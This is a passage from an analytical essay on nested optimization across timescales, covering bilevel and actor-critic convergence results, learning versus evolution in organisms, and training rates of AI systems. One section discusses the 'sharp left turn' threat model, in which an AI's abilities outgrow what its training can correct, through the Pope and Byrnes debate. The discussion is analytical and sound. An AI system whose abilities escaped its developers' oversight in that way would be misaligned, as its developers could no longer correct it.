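The chain rule then gives the total derivative, or hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{d\lambda}=\nabla_\lambda F+\Big(\frac{dw^*}{d\lambda}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w F$$

If the inner loss is $G=(w-\lambda)^2/2$ and the outer loss is $F=(w-1)^2/2$, the inner loop moves $w$ to $\lambda$, so $w^*(\lambda)=\lambda$ and $dw^*/d\lambda=1$. The hypergradient is then $\lambda-1$, and the outer loss is smallest at $\lambda=1$.

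$F$ doesn't contain $\lambda$ in this example, so the direct effect of $\lambda$ on $F$, $\nabla_\lambda F$, is zero. An outer loop that followed only the direct effect would never change $\lambda$, even if it ran a million times more slowly than the inner loop and $w$ settled completely before each outer step. The outer loop can change $\lambda$ only because its update includes the inner loop's response to $\lambda$, which a gap in speed doesn't provide by itself.

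### An inner loop that stops early

Real inner loops rarely finish. If the inner loop takes steps of size 0.1, each step changes $w$ to $0.9\,w+0.1\,\lambda$. After ten steps from a starting value $w_0$,

$$w_{10}=0.9^{10}\,w_0+(1-0.9^{10})\,\lambda\approx 0.35\,w_0+0.65\,\lambda$$

The sensitivity of $w$ to $\lambda$ is then 0.65, about two thirds of its full value. How much the shortfall matters depends on where the inner loop starts next time.

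If the inner loop restarts from zero after every outer step, an outer loop that evaluates the result after ten inner steps solves $0.65\,\lambda=1$, so it settles on $\lambda=1.54$ instead of 1.

| Inner steps before each reset | Sensitivity of $w$ to $\lambda$ | Value of $\lambda$ the outer loop settles on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 44 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

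Slowing the outer loop down doesn't remove this bias, because the inner loop still gets only ten steps, however little $\lambda$ changes between outer steps. Similarly, selection acts on what a wasp learns within her lifetime, and her daughters start afresh. Her lineage could evolve for a million years without getting any closer to the genes that would be best for a wasp with unlimited time to learn. If only the ten-step result matters, 1.54 is the right answer and there is no bias.

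If the inner loop instead continues from its last value of $w$, the bias disappears from the final answer. The process can settle only where both variables stop changing, which requires $w=\lambda$ for $w$ and $w=1$ for $\lambda$.

### The same problem with equal step sizes

Carrying $w$ over makes it possible to drop the long inner loop altogether. Let each round consist of one inner step of size $\beta$ and one outer step of size $\alpha$, and let the outer loop use the current $w$ as a stand-in for $w^*(\lambda)$:

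$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\beta\,(w_k-\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-\alpha\,(w_{k+1}-1)$$

When the steps are small and the variables are measured as distances from 1, this is the two-variable system used earlier to test singular perturbation theory, with $\varepsilon=\alpha/\beta$. Equal step sizes give $\varepsilon=1$, well above the 0.25 at which the fast and slow modes merge, so the system has no separate timescales, but it still solves the nested problem. Starting from zero with $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, $\lambda$ overshoots to about 1.28, swings back and settles at 1.

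| Method | Inner step size | Outer step size | Rounds until $\lambda$ stays within 1% of its best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps, wide gap | 0.1 | 0.001 | about 4,600 |
| Plain steps, no gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 78 |
| Corrected steps, no gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 44 |

Here the wide gap only slows the method down. The correction in the last row comes from STABLE, an algorithm that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Single-Timescale Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*. An earlier two-timescale method, TTSA, needed the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ to go to zero. Chen and colleagues traced this to the way it used a lagging $w$ in place of $w^*(\lambda)$. STABLE predicts how far the inner solution will shift when $\lambda$ moves, and shifts $w$ by that amount straight away:

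$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\beta\,\nabla_wG+\frac{dw^*}{d\lambda}\,(\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k)$$

In the example, $dw^*/d\lambda=1$, so if $w$ and $\lambda$ start equal, they stay equal, and the oscillation vanishes. In general, STABLE can only estimate the derivative, and it needs the outer step size to stay below a fixed multiple of the inner one.

The usual measure of such methods is how many random samples they need to bring the average squared hypergradient below a target δ. TTSA's bound grows like $\delta^{-2.5}$ and STABLE's like $\delta^{-2}$, the same rate as ordinary gradient descent on a single objective. With δ = 0.01 and equal constants, the bound is 100,000 samples for TTSA and 10,000 for STABLE. STABLE's designers also tested it on three datasets, choosing penalties for a simple classifier, and it used fewer samples than TTSA and a method with a full inner loop.

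The prediction takes more computation than the rival methods because it involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each inner variable. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of inner variables, compared with the square for the rival methods, so for 1,000 variables the difference is roughly a factor of 1,000.

### Why the gap was in the proofs

Chen, Sun and Yin (2021) found in *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems* that even the correction is unnecessary for the improved rate. They studied plain alternating gradient steps, under the name ALSET, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a fixed proportion, and again obtained $\delta^{-2}$.

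The improvement came from the proof, with no new kind of step. Every outer step moves the inner loop's target. Earlier proofs allowed for an error of order $\alpha^2/\beta$ from this movement, plus one of order $\beta^2$ from noise in the inner steps. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and small, $\alpha^2/\beta$ is far larger than $\beta^2$, so the outer steps had to shrink faster than the inner ones to balance the two errors.

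The ALSET proof splits the target's movement into an average part and a random part. The average part fades as the outer loop approaches its solution. The random part largely cancels out if $w^*(\lambda)$ is smooth, and Chen and colleagues showed that the earlier papers' assumptions already guaranteed this smoothness. The remainder is of order $\alpha^2$, which is no worse than the noise in the inner steps. For this class of problems, then, the growing gap between step sizes came from how people had proved convergence.

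In these papers, however, "single-timescale" means only that the ratio of step sizes doesn't go to zero. A method with a constant ratio of 1 to 100 would qualify, although its two quantities could differ in effective rate by as much as many pairs that biologists put on different levels. ALSET's theorem requires larger inner steps, relative to the outer ones, when $G$ has a shallower minimum. Even equal step sizes don't guarantee equal timescales, because the rate also depends on curvature. With a step size of 0.1, the inner loop settles in about 10 steps if the curvature is 1, but takes about 1,000 if the curvature is 0.01.

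The number of inner steps per outer step can also grow with κ, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the inner problem. ALSET's best bound in terms of κ uses a number of inner steps proportional to $\kappa^4$. Each step is proportionally smaller, so the extra steps average out noise more than they let the inner loop settle further.

### Later results and their limits

Later bilevel methods with momentum cut the sample bound to $\delta^{-1.5}$, but they need extra assumptions or running averages. Work in 2026 has concentrated on improving the efficiency of single-loop methods, which take one inner step for each outer step. A single-loop method can still have two timescales, as TTSA does.

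*On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2026) studies methods that avoid inverting the matrix by keeping a running estimate of the term that contains the inverse. These methods update three quantities that depend on one another, so an error in one affects the others. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) presents a method that uses no second derivatives. Its bound is proportional to $\kappa^{9}$ or $\kappa^{11}$, depending on how smooth the problem is. For κ = 10, those factors are a billion and a hundred billion. These are worst-case bounds, so they show that the method converges but don't predict how long it will take.

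All these bilevel theorems assume that $G$ is strongly convex in $w$, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and no flat directions. The hypergradient depends on this assumption because it uses the inverse of the matrix $\nabla^2_{ww}G$. If $G=(w_1+w_2-\lambda)^2/2$, that inverse doesn't exist. The inner loop then determines only the sum of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and their individual final values depend on where they started.

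Large neural networks have many such flat directions. Researchers still apply the bilevel form to them, as the title of *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) indicates, but the theorems don't carry over. Chen and colleagues claim that the ALSET result explains why simple gradient steps work so well on nested problems in practice. It does for strongly convex problems, but for large language models it is at most a reason to expect that equal rates needn't make training fail. STABLE's correction would be infeasible at that scale, since the matrix for GPT-3's 175 billion weights would have about $3\times10^{22}$ entries.

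Results for actor-critic learning have also moved away from separated step sizes. The ALSET paper gave a bound of $\delta^{-2}$ with proportional step sizes, against $\delta^{-2.5}$ for an earlier single-loop method, but its bound required a linear critic and an independent sample for each update. *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) nearly matched that rate for an agent learning from one continuous stream of experience, which is closer to how people use the method.

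Those bounds concern reaching a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, which may be far from the best policy. Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, proved that an agent with finitely many states gets within δ of the best policy after a number of samples proportional to $\delta^{-3}$. The earlier bounds had implied only $\delta^{-4}$. Their result uses step sizes for the actor and the critic that both shrink like $k^{-2/3}$.

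The strongest recent claim comes from *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026), where ε is an accuracy, like δ, and not a ratio of timescales. Apart from logarithmic factors, its rate is close to the best possible. It requires only that some policy lets the agent reach every state from every other. The proof measures the actor's and critic's errors separately, shows that each tends to shrink, and bounds how much each can add to the other. The result applies to particular actor updates that improve the policy more directly than plain gradient steps.

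### Dependence instead of speed

In these results, $w$ and $\lambda$ keep different roles even though their step sizes can become equal. The inner loop still minimizes $G$ with $\lambda$ held fixed, and the outer loop still improves $F$ while accounting for how $w$ responds to $\lambda$. This suggests that a process can also be identified as the outer loop if its updates account for how the other process responds, while the other process's updates take the outer loop's current state as given.

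Herty and colleagues designed their algorithm for multi-level problems by starting with a hierarchy of decisions, like the one between the manufacturer and the distributor in their example. Because of this hierarchy, they gave the two populations of candidate solutions different speeds. They also extended the method to three levels, in which each decision-maker's problem contains the solution of the next one down. The hierarchy would be the same if all three populations moved at one speed, though their proof would no longer apply.

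The dependence criterion also handles cases that the speed criterion gets wrong because they have two timescales but no outer loop that evaluates an inner one. Konda and Tsitsiklis describe a method in which a fast quantity produces noisy estimates and a slow one keeps their running average. The gap in rates grows without limit, which makes the answer more accurate, though the method would converge without it. The average has no effect on the estimates, so it doesn't shape a learner. In a second case, an algorithm tracks slow changes in its surroundings, as a heating controller might follow the seasons without affecting them.

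Two competing firms show the difference between speed and dependence more clearly. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. Each firm keeps adjusting its output in the direction it calculates will raise its profit.

| What the firms allow for | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each treats the other's output as fixed | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
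| Firm 1 allows for firm 2's response | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Each allows for a response by the other | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

If firm 2 treats firm 1's output as fixed, it responds to each extra unit from firm 1 by producing half a unit less. In the second row, firm 1 takes this response into account, so it is solving a bilevel problem with firm 2 as the inner loop. None of the results in the table depends on how fast the firms adjust. In the first row, firm 1 could adjust a thousand times more slowly than firm 2, and both would still end up producing 4. That would count as two levels on the timescale view, even though there would be no nested optimization.

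Speed matters again if firm 1 can't calculate firm 2's response and has to learn by comparing results. It might produce one amount for a while, then a slightly different amount, and keep whichever earned more. Firm 1 ends up producing 6 if each trial lasts long enough for firm 2 to react, because the comparison then includes the reaction, and 4 if the trials are too short for that.

Natural selection is in the second position. It doesn't compute a hypergradient, but it compares females by how many offspring they leave, which depends partly on what they learned. Evolution can improve learning because these comparisons take long enough to include the effects of learning. Such a process needs trials that outlast the response, which is a much weaker requirement than a step-size ratio that goes to zero.

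Dependence is therefore a better criterion for nested optimization than speed. It applies at any ratio of rates, and it excludes running averages and changes of season. But it is less useful for prediction, because knowing that $w$ responds to $\lambda$ doesn't justify replacing $w$ with $w^*(\lambda)$. At equal step sizes, that replacement would miss the overshoot to 1.28. Using the criterion also requires knowing what each process improves, which an engineer can read off the formulas for $F$ and $G$ but a biologist has to infer.

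### When each quantity responds to the other

The criterion works least well when both processes respond to each other in the same way. In the last row of the firms' table, each firm expects that if it produces one more unit, the other will cut its output by half a unit. Both therefore produce more and earn less than in the first row. Each firm treats the other as its inner loop, so neither is the outer loop, and making one firm slower doesn't change that.

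In actor-critic learning, the critic's target also depends on the policy, and the actor's next change depends on the critic. *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) treats this mutual dependence as a feedback loop, with proportional step sizes and one critic step per actor step. In a small-gain argument, errors die out if they shrink on each trip around the loop. For example, if an error of 1 in the critic causes an error of 0.5 in the actor, and an error of 1 in the actor causes an error of 1.5 in the critic, a full trip multiplies errors by 0.75. Slowing the actor is one way to bring this product below 1, but keeping the two step sizes in a fixed proportion can be enough.

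The speeds can even be reversed. In 2023, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin made the actor fast and the critic slow and proved that the method still converges, a result that *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) describes as surprising. The pair behaves like policy iteration, which evaluates one policy fully and then improves it, when the actor is slow, and like value iteration, which finds the best actions for the current estimates and then updates the estimates, when the critic is slow. In both versions the actor and critic respond to each other, so dependence alone doesn't identify which one is the outer loop. The difference in speed does, because the faster one has nearly settled whenever the slower one moves.

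## How wide the gaps are in organisms and in AI training

How much the continuum argument matters in practice depends on how far apart the rates are in real animals and training runs. Researchers have measured some of these rates, but a few of the most widely repeated figures are assumptions.

### Rates in organisms

| Process | Typical time for an appreciable change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve-cell activity | Milliseconds | Recordings of nerve signals |
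| Synaptic change | Seconds to days | The stages that Gastaldi and colleagues describe |
| Lifetime learning | Within a day for a wasp learning a colour, years for a child learning a language | The wasp-breeding experiment; everyday observation |
| Culture | Days for a fashion, over a million years for some stone tools | History and archaeology |
| Genetic evolution | About five months for better learning in wasps, often far longer | The wasp-breeding experiment |

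The ranges overlap, so no single gap between learning and evolution holds for all of life, though the gap can be clearer in individual cases. *Nasonia* wasps take about two weeks per generation in the laboratory, so the ten generations in which selection improved their learning lasted about 140 days. Each female learned her colour within a day, which makes the ratio at least about 140 to 1. In the two-variable example used to test singular perturbation theory, a ratio of about 100 to 1 was enough to make the reduced model accurate to 1%.

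Species that learn all their lives have a narrower gap. If learning lasts as long as a generation, evolution is slower only by the number of generations it needs. If it needs ten, the ratio is ten to one, and at that ratio the same reduced model was wrong by 13%.

Rates also differ inside single cells. The bacterium *E. coli* steers towards food using a switch protein called CheY. One chemical change to CheY (phosphorylation) works the switch, and a much slower one (acetylation) adjusts its sensitivity. Kuchling, Fields and Levin (2022), in *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales*, call the slow process a "metaprocessor", a component that regulates another process. They suggest that slowness makes up for a lack of memory. A thermostat, for example, needs no record of past temperatures because the room warms and cools slowly.

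Kuchling and colleagues argue that such regulators should evolve wherever selection pressures vary on several timescales, because a regulated system then uses less energy than an unregulated one. If so, gaps between rates should be common in organisms. But they add that whether something counts as a metaprocessor depends on how we divide up the larger system. A thermostat, for example, is a switch that responds to heat, and it regulates a furnace only if we treat the two as parts of one system.

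### Cases that fill the gaps

In 2003, Takehito Yoshida and colleagues showed that treating an organism's genes as fixed while its population rises and falls, as ecologists often do, can give the wrong answer. They kept microscopic animals called rotifers in laboratory vessels with the green algae that rotifers eat. Some vessels held a single clone of algae, with almost no genetic variation for selection to act on. Others held several clones, and those better defended against rotifers were worse at competing with other algae.

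With one algal clone, the populations had short cycles, and the rotifers peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the algae. With several clones, the cycles were longer, and rotifers peaked when algae were near their scarcest. Defended clones became more common when rotifers were plentiful and less common when rotifers were rare, so the genetic makeup of the algae changed within each cycle, about as fast as the ecological conditions. This is contrary to the ordering that Vanchurin and colleagues propose, in which the environment changes fastest and the genotype slowest. But these were changes in the frequency of existing clones, and complex new traits may take much longer to evolve.

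Selection can also happen inside one body. After an infection, B cells, the cells that make antibodies, gather in the lymph nodes and mutate their antibody genes at about a million times the normal rate. Cells whose antibodies bind the invader well get the signals they need to survive and divide, while most of the others die. Over a few weeks, the antibodies bind more tightly. The cells meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection on a timescale that also suits lifetime learning, and the improved cells die with the animal, as its memories do.

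Culture covers the widest range of timescales. Slang can change in a few years, but early humans made stone hand axes in broadly the same form for more than a million years. In 2012, the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in animals' bodies. Both rates looked slower when he measured them over longer periods, but technology still changed faster after he allowed for this. Comparing ten years of technology with a million years of fossils would therefore exaggerate a real difference, which is the mistake Bourrat warned about in comparing organisms with species.

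### Rates in AI training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough about one family of its models to give several rates. V3 is a language model it released in December 2024. R1-Zero is a version of V3 that DeepSeek trained further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The rates may differ for newer models and other companies' models.

| Process | Average interval | Basis |
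|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the context | 0.05 seconds per token | Output of 20 to 22 tokens per second in DeepSeek's public service in early 2025 |
| Gradient step in V3's main training | 20 seconds | About 63 million tokens per step, and 3.7 days per trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement-learning update to R1-Zero | 70 seconds | 10,400 updates in about 198 hours |
| Release of a new model or version | Usually one to three months | DeepSeek's release dates in 2025 |

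Gradient steps and reinforcement-learning updates differ by a factor of only 3.5. They also aren't nested, since they change the same weights at different stages of training. In-context adaptation and reinforcement learning do form an inner and an outer loop. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens in answer to a question, and later up to 65,536, so it could make tens of thousands of small adaptations to its own text before it received any reward.

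The size of a gap depends heavily on whether we compare single steps or how long each process takes to settle. A gradient step takes about 400 times as long as a token. But V3's main training took about 240,000 steps over about 54 days, so one step changed the weights very little. The whole of that training took about 100 million times as long as a token. The ratio of 400 reflects update frequency, while the ratio of 100 million is closer to a comparison of effective rates, although adapting to a context also takes more than one token.

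Rounds of the search for good training settings have no typical length. Extensive tuning is not feasible for very large runs, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, quoted by Pope (2023) in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, so OpenAI predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. With the same hardware and efficiency, a trial using a thousandth of the compute of a 54-day run would take 78 minutes, and one using a ten-thousandth would take 8 minutes. One round can therefore take minutes or months, depending on how small a trial the developers will trust.

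### Weights that change during use

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that the models publicly available in January 2025 could accumulate new knowledge only within a context or during training, though he expected later systems to be different. The gap between context and weights in such a model is as wide as it can be, but only because developers switch off the slow process of updating the weights, so the gap isn't evidence about whether learning needs one.

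Other deployed systems keep changing their weights. For years, some recommendation and advertising systems have updated their weights from users' clicks as they come in. In September 2025, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It released a version, collected data on which suggestions people accepted, and used that data for the next training step. Each round took an hour and a half to two hours.

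Cursor's method shortens the interval between versions from months to hours, in a product that many people use. The model still does not learn within a session, because its weights stay fixed until the next version arrives. It is less clear whether any general-purpose chatbot now changes its weights within a single conversation, because developers disclose little about how their products run.

### A small case with known rates

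Miconi set all the rates in his simulation of three nested loops, so they are known. Each trial simulated 1,000 milliseconds in 50 steps.

| What changes | Loop | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural activity | Within a trial | Time constant of 100 milliseconds |
| Each connection's trace of recent activity | Links the loops | Time constant of 1,000 milliseconds |
| Learned changes to connections | Across the trials of one task | Once per trial, or every 1,000 milliseconds |
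| Innate connections and their capacity to change | Across generations | Once per generation of 400 trials, or every 400 seconds |

The rates of the two inner loops are only ten times apart, and the trace, which changes at an intermediate speed, links them. It is a fading record of the random disturbances to each connection's target cell and of the input that arrived with them. When feedback comes, the network multiplies the trace by the reward and adds the result to the connection's strength. Without the trace, the feedback would come too late to affect the connections that produced the response.

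Miconi also ran the experiment with learning in the connections switched off. The networks then failed both on the tasks they had evolved with and on the new one, even though neural activity could still carry information within each trial. This is good evidence that the middle loop was necessary in a network of only 70 cells. It isn't always necessary, since larger networks in other studies have managed similar tasks with fixed connections. The result also doesn't show that the loops had to be ten times and 400 times apart.

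The wider, 400-fold gap is partly a simplification, because real animals, unlike these networks, learn many tasks and get better at learning new ones. Miconi describes this build-up of experience as a further loop, which he deliberately left out. It would run more slowly than learning one task and faster than evolution, so it would fall inside the gap.

### Pope and Byrnes on what the ratio implies

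Some writers on AI safety expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training can improve them. They often point out that evolution took a very long time to produce the human brain, but people then built a civilization very quickly by evolutionary standards. They argue that gradient descent could likewise produce an inner process that soon improves the system's abilities faster than gradient descent does.

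Pope replies that the sudden change in human history had a special cause, which is that people began using culture to preserve some of what they learned. In most animals, nearly all learning is lost at death. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. If one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

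Pope calls his assumption of two updates per second conservative, but it isn't a measurement, and the result depends directly on it. If a brain made only one lasting change per day, a person would make 7,300 in a generation. With the same one part in 10,000 preserved, culture would be slightly slower than genetic evolution. One change per day is surely too few, but the example shows that the figure of 100,000 means little until someone defines an update. The calculation also treats an update to one brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection on a whole species.

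Pope argues that AI developers avoid this waste by putting most of their compute into one large run rather than into millions of short-lived learners. The imbalance is modest even in meta-learning. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for finding starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop. Pope advises anyone worried about an evolution-like inner optimizer to look for a part that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does.

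DeepSeek's figures show how much that test depends on what we count. A model writing continuously at 21 tokens per second for two months, until the next release, would produce about 110 million tokens. That is only about a tenth of Pope's figure, but a popular service runs a huge number of conversations at once. Each conversation also starts afresh, like each new animal in Pope's account. The context isn't a set of parameters, so Pope's test as worded would miss this case. But Kirsch and Schmidhuber's proof implies that behaviour alone doesn't settle what counts as a parameter.

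Byrnes also rejects the comparison with evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), but he matches the loops differently. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Byrnes compares the genome to the program that researchers write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model in use. Evolution then corresponds at most to a search over a few settings in the program.

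On this matching, the outer loop of AI development gets very little information. Byrnes expects that early AGI would need at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year, to learn about the world from scratch. If each run took three months, developers could do 40 consecutive runs in ten years. Picking the best of 1,024 parallel runs each time would provide ten bits per round, or 400 bits in total. That might be enough to adjust some settings, but not to design a learning algorithm from nothing. This limit would not apply if short trials were informative, since a 78-minute trial could be repeated over 67,000 times in ten years.

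Byrnes thinks the division into outer and inner loops is unhelpful for a person who learns while solving a problem. What the person works out in the first five minutes changes how they think in the next five, and they learn and solve problems by the same process. This applies the continuum view's second premise, that training and use are the same kind of process, to people. The premise doesn't extend to evolution, which can't change how a person thinks partway through a problem.

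Critics have questioned how much Pope's mechanism explains. Many animals pass on information outside their genes, for instance by letting their young copy them, so human culture did not remove an absolute barrier to doing so. One reader of his essay pointed out that humans seem to have made a second leap with the rise of farming societies, long after culture began. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that Pope's standard of evidence would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread him, and that he had meant to reject two patterns of argument: inferring a sharp left turn in AI from the one in human evolution, and trying to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

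Byrnes's 2025 essay makes the most damaging criticism. He argues that progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, and that Pope mainly explains how ideas are passed on. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper, and no new data from outside, would come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes also imagines a designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone. Over 5,000 generations they go from stone tools to nuclear weapons, though their brains stay basically the same.

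In this story, the outer loop takes no steps while the inner loop's abilities keep growing, so the number of inner steps per outer step can't determine whether a leap occurs. Even a billion inner steps per outer step would not produce a leap if every learner started from nothing. It matters more whether the inner loop can evaluate its own results and keep the good ones. Pope's account of culture also depends on keeping results.

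### Where the evidence is strong and where it is missing

The wasp experiment provides the best evidence of a gap between learning and evolution because it gives a duration for each. The rotifers and algae provide equally good evidence that selection need not be slow. Together, these cases show that evolution is not always a separate, slower level than the processes it acts on, though it may be in some species.

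AI systems have a clear gap between fixed weights and a changing context, but developers can choose to narrow it by training on data from use, as Cursor did. This supports the continuum argument's premise that designers can set the spacing between timescales. It gives weaker support to the idea that actual systems lie along a continuum, since most of the known intervals come from different companies, products or stages of training. A fair test would need the settling times of the context, the weights and the training recipe within one system, but developers publish update counts far more often than settling times. Data on human culture are also incomplete, because nobody has measured how much of what one generation learns reaches the next.

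## Whether a timescale gap is enough to make a level agentic

Many slow processes shape faster ones without pursuing a goal. A learning-rate schedule, which might halve the step size every 100,000 steps, strongly affects how a model's weights move between halvings. Soil takes centuries to form under a forest, and its depth and acidity help determine which seedlings survive each spring. A thermostat's setting may drift by a degree over five years as its spring ages, while the room reaches the current setting within an hour or so.

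These slow variables help to determine where the fast ones settle, as singular perturbation theory requires. The ratio of fast to slow timescales, ε, is about 0.00002 for the thermostat, far smaller than the ratio of 1 to 140 between a wasp's learning and the evolution of her lineage. If a small ε were enough to make a level agentic, the thermostat's ageing spring would be a better candidate than evolution.

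A defender of the timescale view could answer that the spring doesn't select anything according to the room's results, and could narrow the claim to say that a slow level is agentic if it also selects. Natural selection is the hard case for this claim because it is usually slow, retains variants according to their results and produces organs that look designed. To settle this, we need tests of agency that don't depend on speed.

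### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise slips on ice to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$. Going right finds the cheese with probability

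$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.70$$

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

A second check stops the action from affecting the outcome. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. A mouse that chose its direction to get cheese would no longer have a reason to take the cheese's location into account. If its direction still depended on that location, something other than the effect of its choice would have to explain why.

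The fixed learning-rate schedule and the ageing spring fail because neither responds to results. Soil fails only the second check. Conifer needles can make soil more acidic, so the soil does respond to a change in the trees. But it would respond the same way if the trees grew equally well on any soil, so its response doesn't depend on how its acidity affects them.

Even feedback isn't enough to make a level agentic. Some schedules halve the step size whenever the loss stops falling, and they would go on halving it even if smaller steps began to make the loss worse. Similarly, if somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room.

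However, designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent together. Similarly, they consider the reinforcement learning training process to be an agent, but not, in general, the trained policy, because its weights are frozen and it won't adapt when its actions have different effects. On their account, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

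Some trained policies do adapt. The recurrent network that stays with a rewarded lever and leaves an unrewarded one would switch levers if the reward moved, even with frozen weights. A language model can likewise change its plan after reading that a tool now works differently. An inner loop can therefore pass the test during use if it receives information about the changed consequences.

In actor-critic learning, Kenton and colleagues find two agents. The actor chooses actions to maximize the critic's rating, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the actual rewards. A model with fewer variables describes the same system as one agent. Kenton and colleagues measure each response after learning has settled, so the number of agents doesn't depend on which component learns faster.

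### Natural selection under the causal test

The wasp-breeding experiment nearly carries out both checks on a lineage. Learning improved in the selected lines, where a female's choice of colour determined whether she became a founder. It did not change consistently in the control lines, where founders were chosen at random, whatever colour they had picked. A fuller test would add lines founded by females that chose the wrong colour, to see whether their descendants learned worse or came to avoid the training colour.

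Like the training of a policy, a population under selection therefore seems to pass the test if the changed consequences last long enough. A wasp lineage would hardly respond within a day, but the selected lines had responded within ten generations.

It doesn't follow that natural selection is an agent. The makeup of the population adapts, but the rule stays the same: variants that leave more offspring become more common. The rule would not change even if it led to extinction. In house mice, the *t* gene spreads among sperm even where it wipes out small breeding groups. The wasp experimenters, by contrast, would presumably have changed their rule if it had failed.

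| Slow process | Does it select? | Would its product adapt to changed consequences? | Would its own rule adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing of a thermostat's spring | No | No | No |
| Soil formation | No | No | No |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No, unless developers intervene |
| Natural selection in a meadow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breeding by experimenters | Yes | Yes | Presumably |

The gap and the selection can be the same in the last two rows, so neither explains why only the breeders' rule would adapt.

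Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables a model includes, but they warn that their procedure can identify agents that aren't there unless several assumptions hold. One assumption is that agents choose the best available policy in every situation, which populations under selection often fail to do. The procedure therefore may not support the view that a population is an agent just because it adapts.

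### Agent or device

A different test compares two descriptions of what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a device if a rule linking inputs to outputs describes it better, and an agent if a goal does. They start with even odds and update them using the system's observed behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}$$

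Each $M$ is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over all descriptions of that kind.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. Under the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. The odds below come from their reported likelihoods.

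| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the agent description allowed goals to change, it easily beat the device description, but otherwise it lost. So whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on both its behaviour and which goals the observer considers.

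A thermostat is a borderline agent because its device description, "heat when it is cold", is about as simple as its agent description, "keep the room near 20°". Natural selection can be a borderline case too. Its device description is that each type's share of the population gets multiplied by its fitness relative to the average, and its agent description is that evolution raises the average number of offspring. If conditions stay constant and each individual's fitness depends only on its own type, both descriptions predict that the average will rise.

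The device and agent descriptions give different predictions for the earlier group of eight cooperators and two defectors. If this group keeps reproducing under the same rules, the cooperators' share falls from 80% to about 9% in ten generations, and the average number of offspring falls from 4.2 to about 1.4. The device description predicts this decline, while the agent description predicts a rise. A defender of the agent description could give evolution a different goal, such as spreading whichever type reproduces fastest, but that would just restate the device description.

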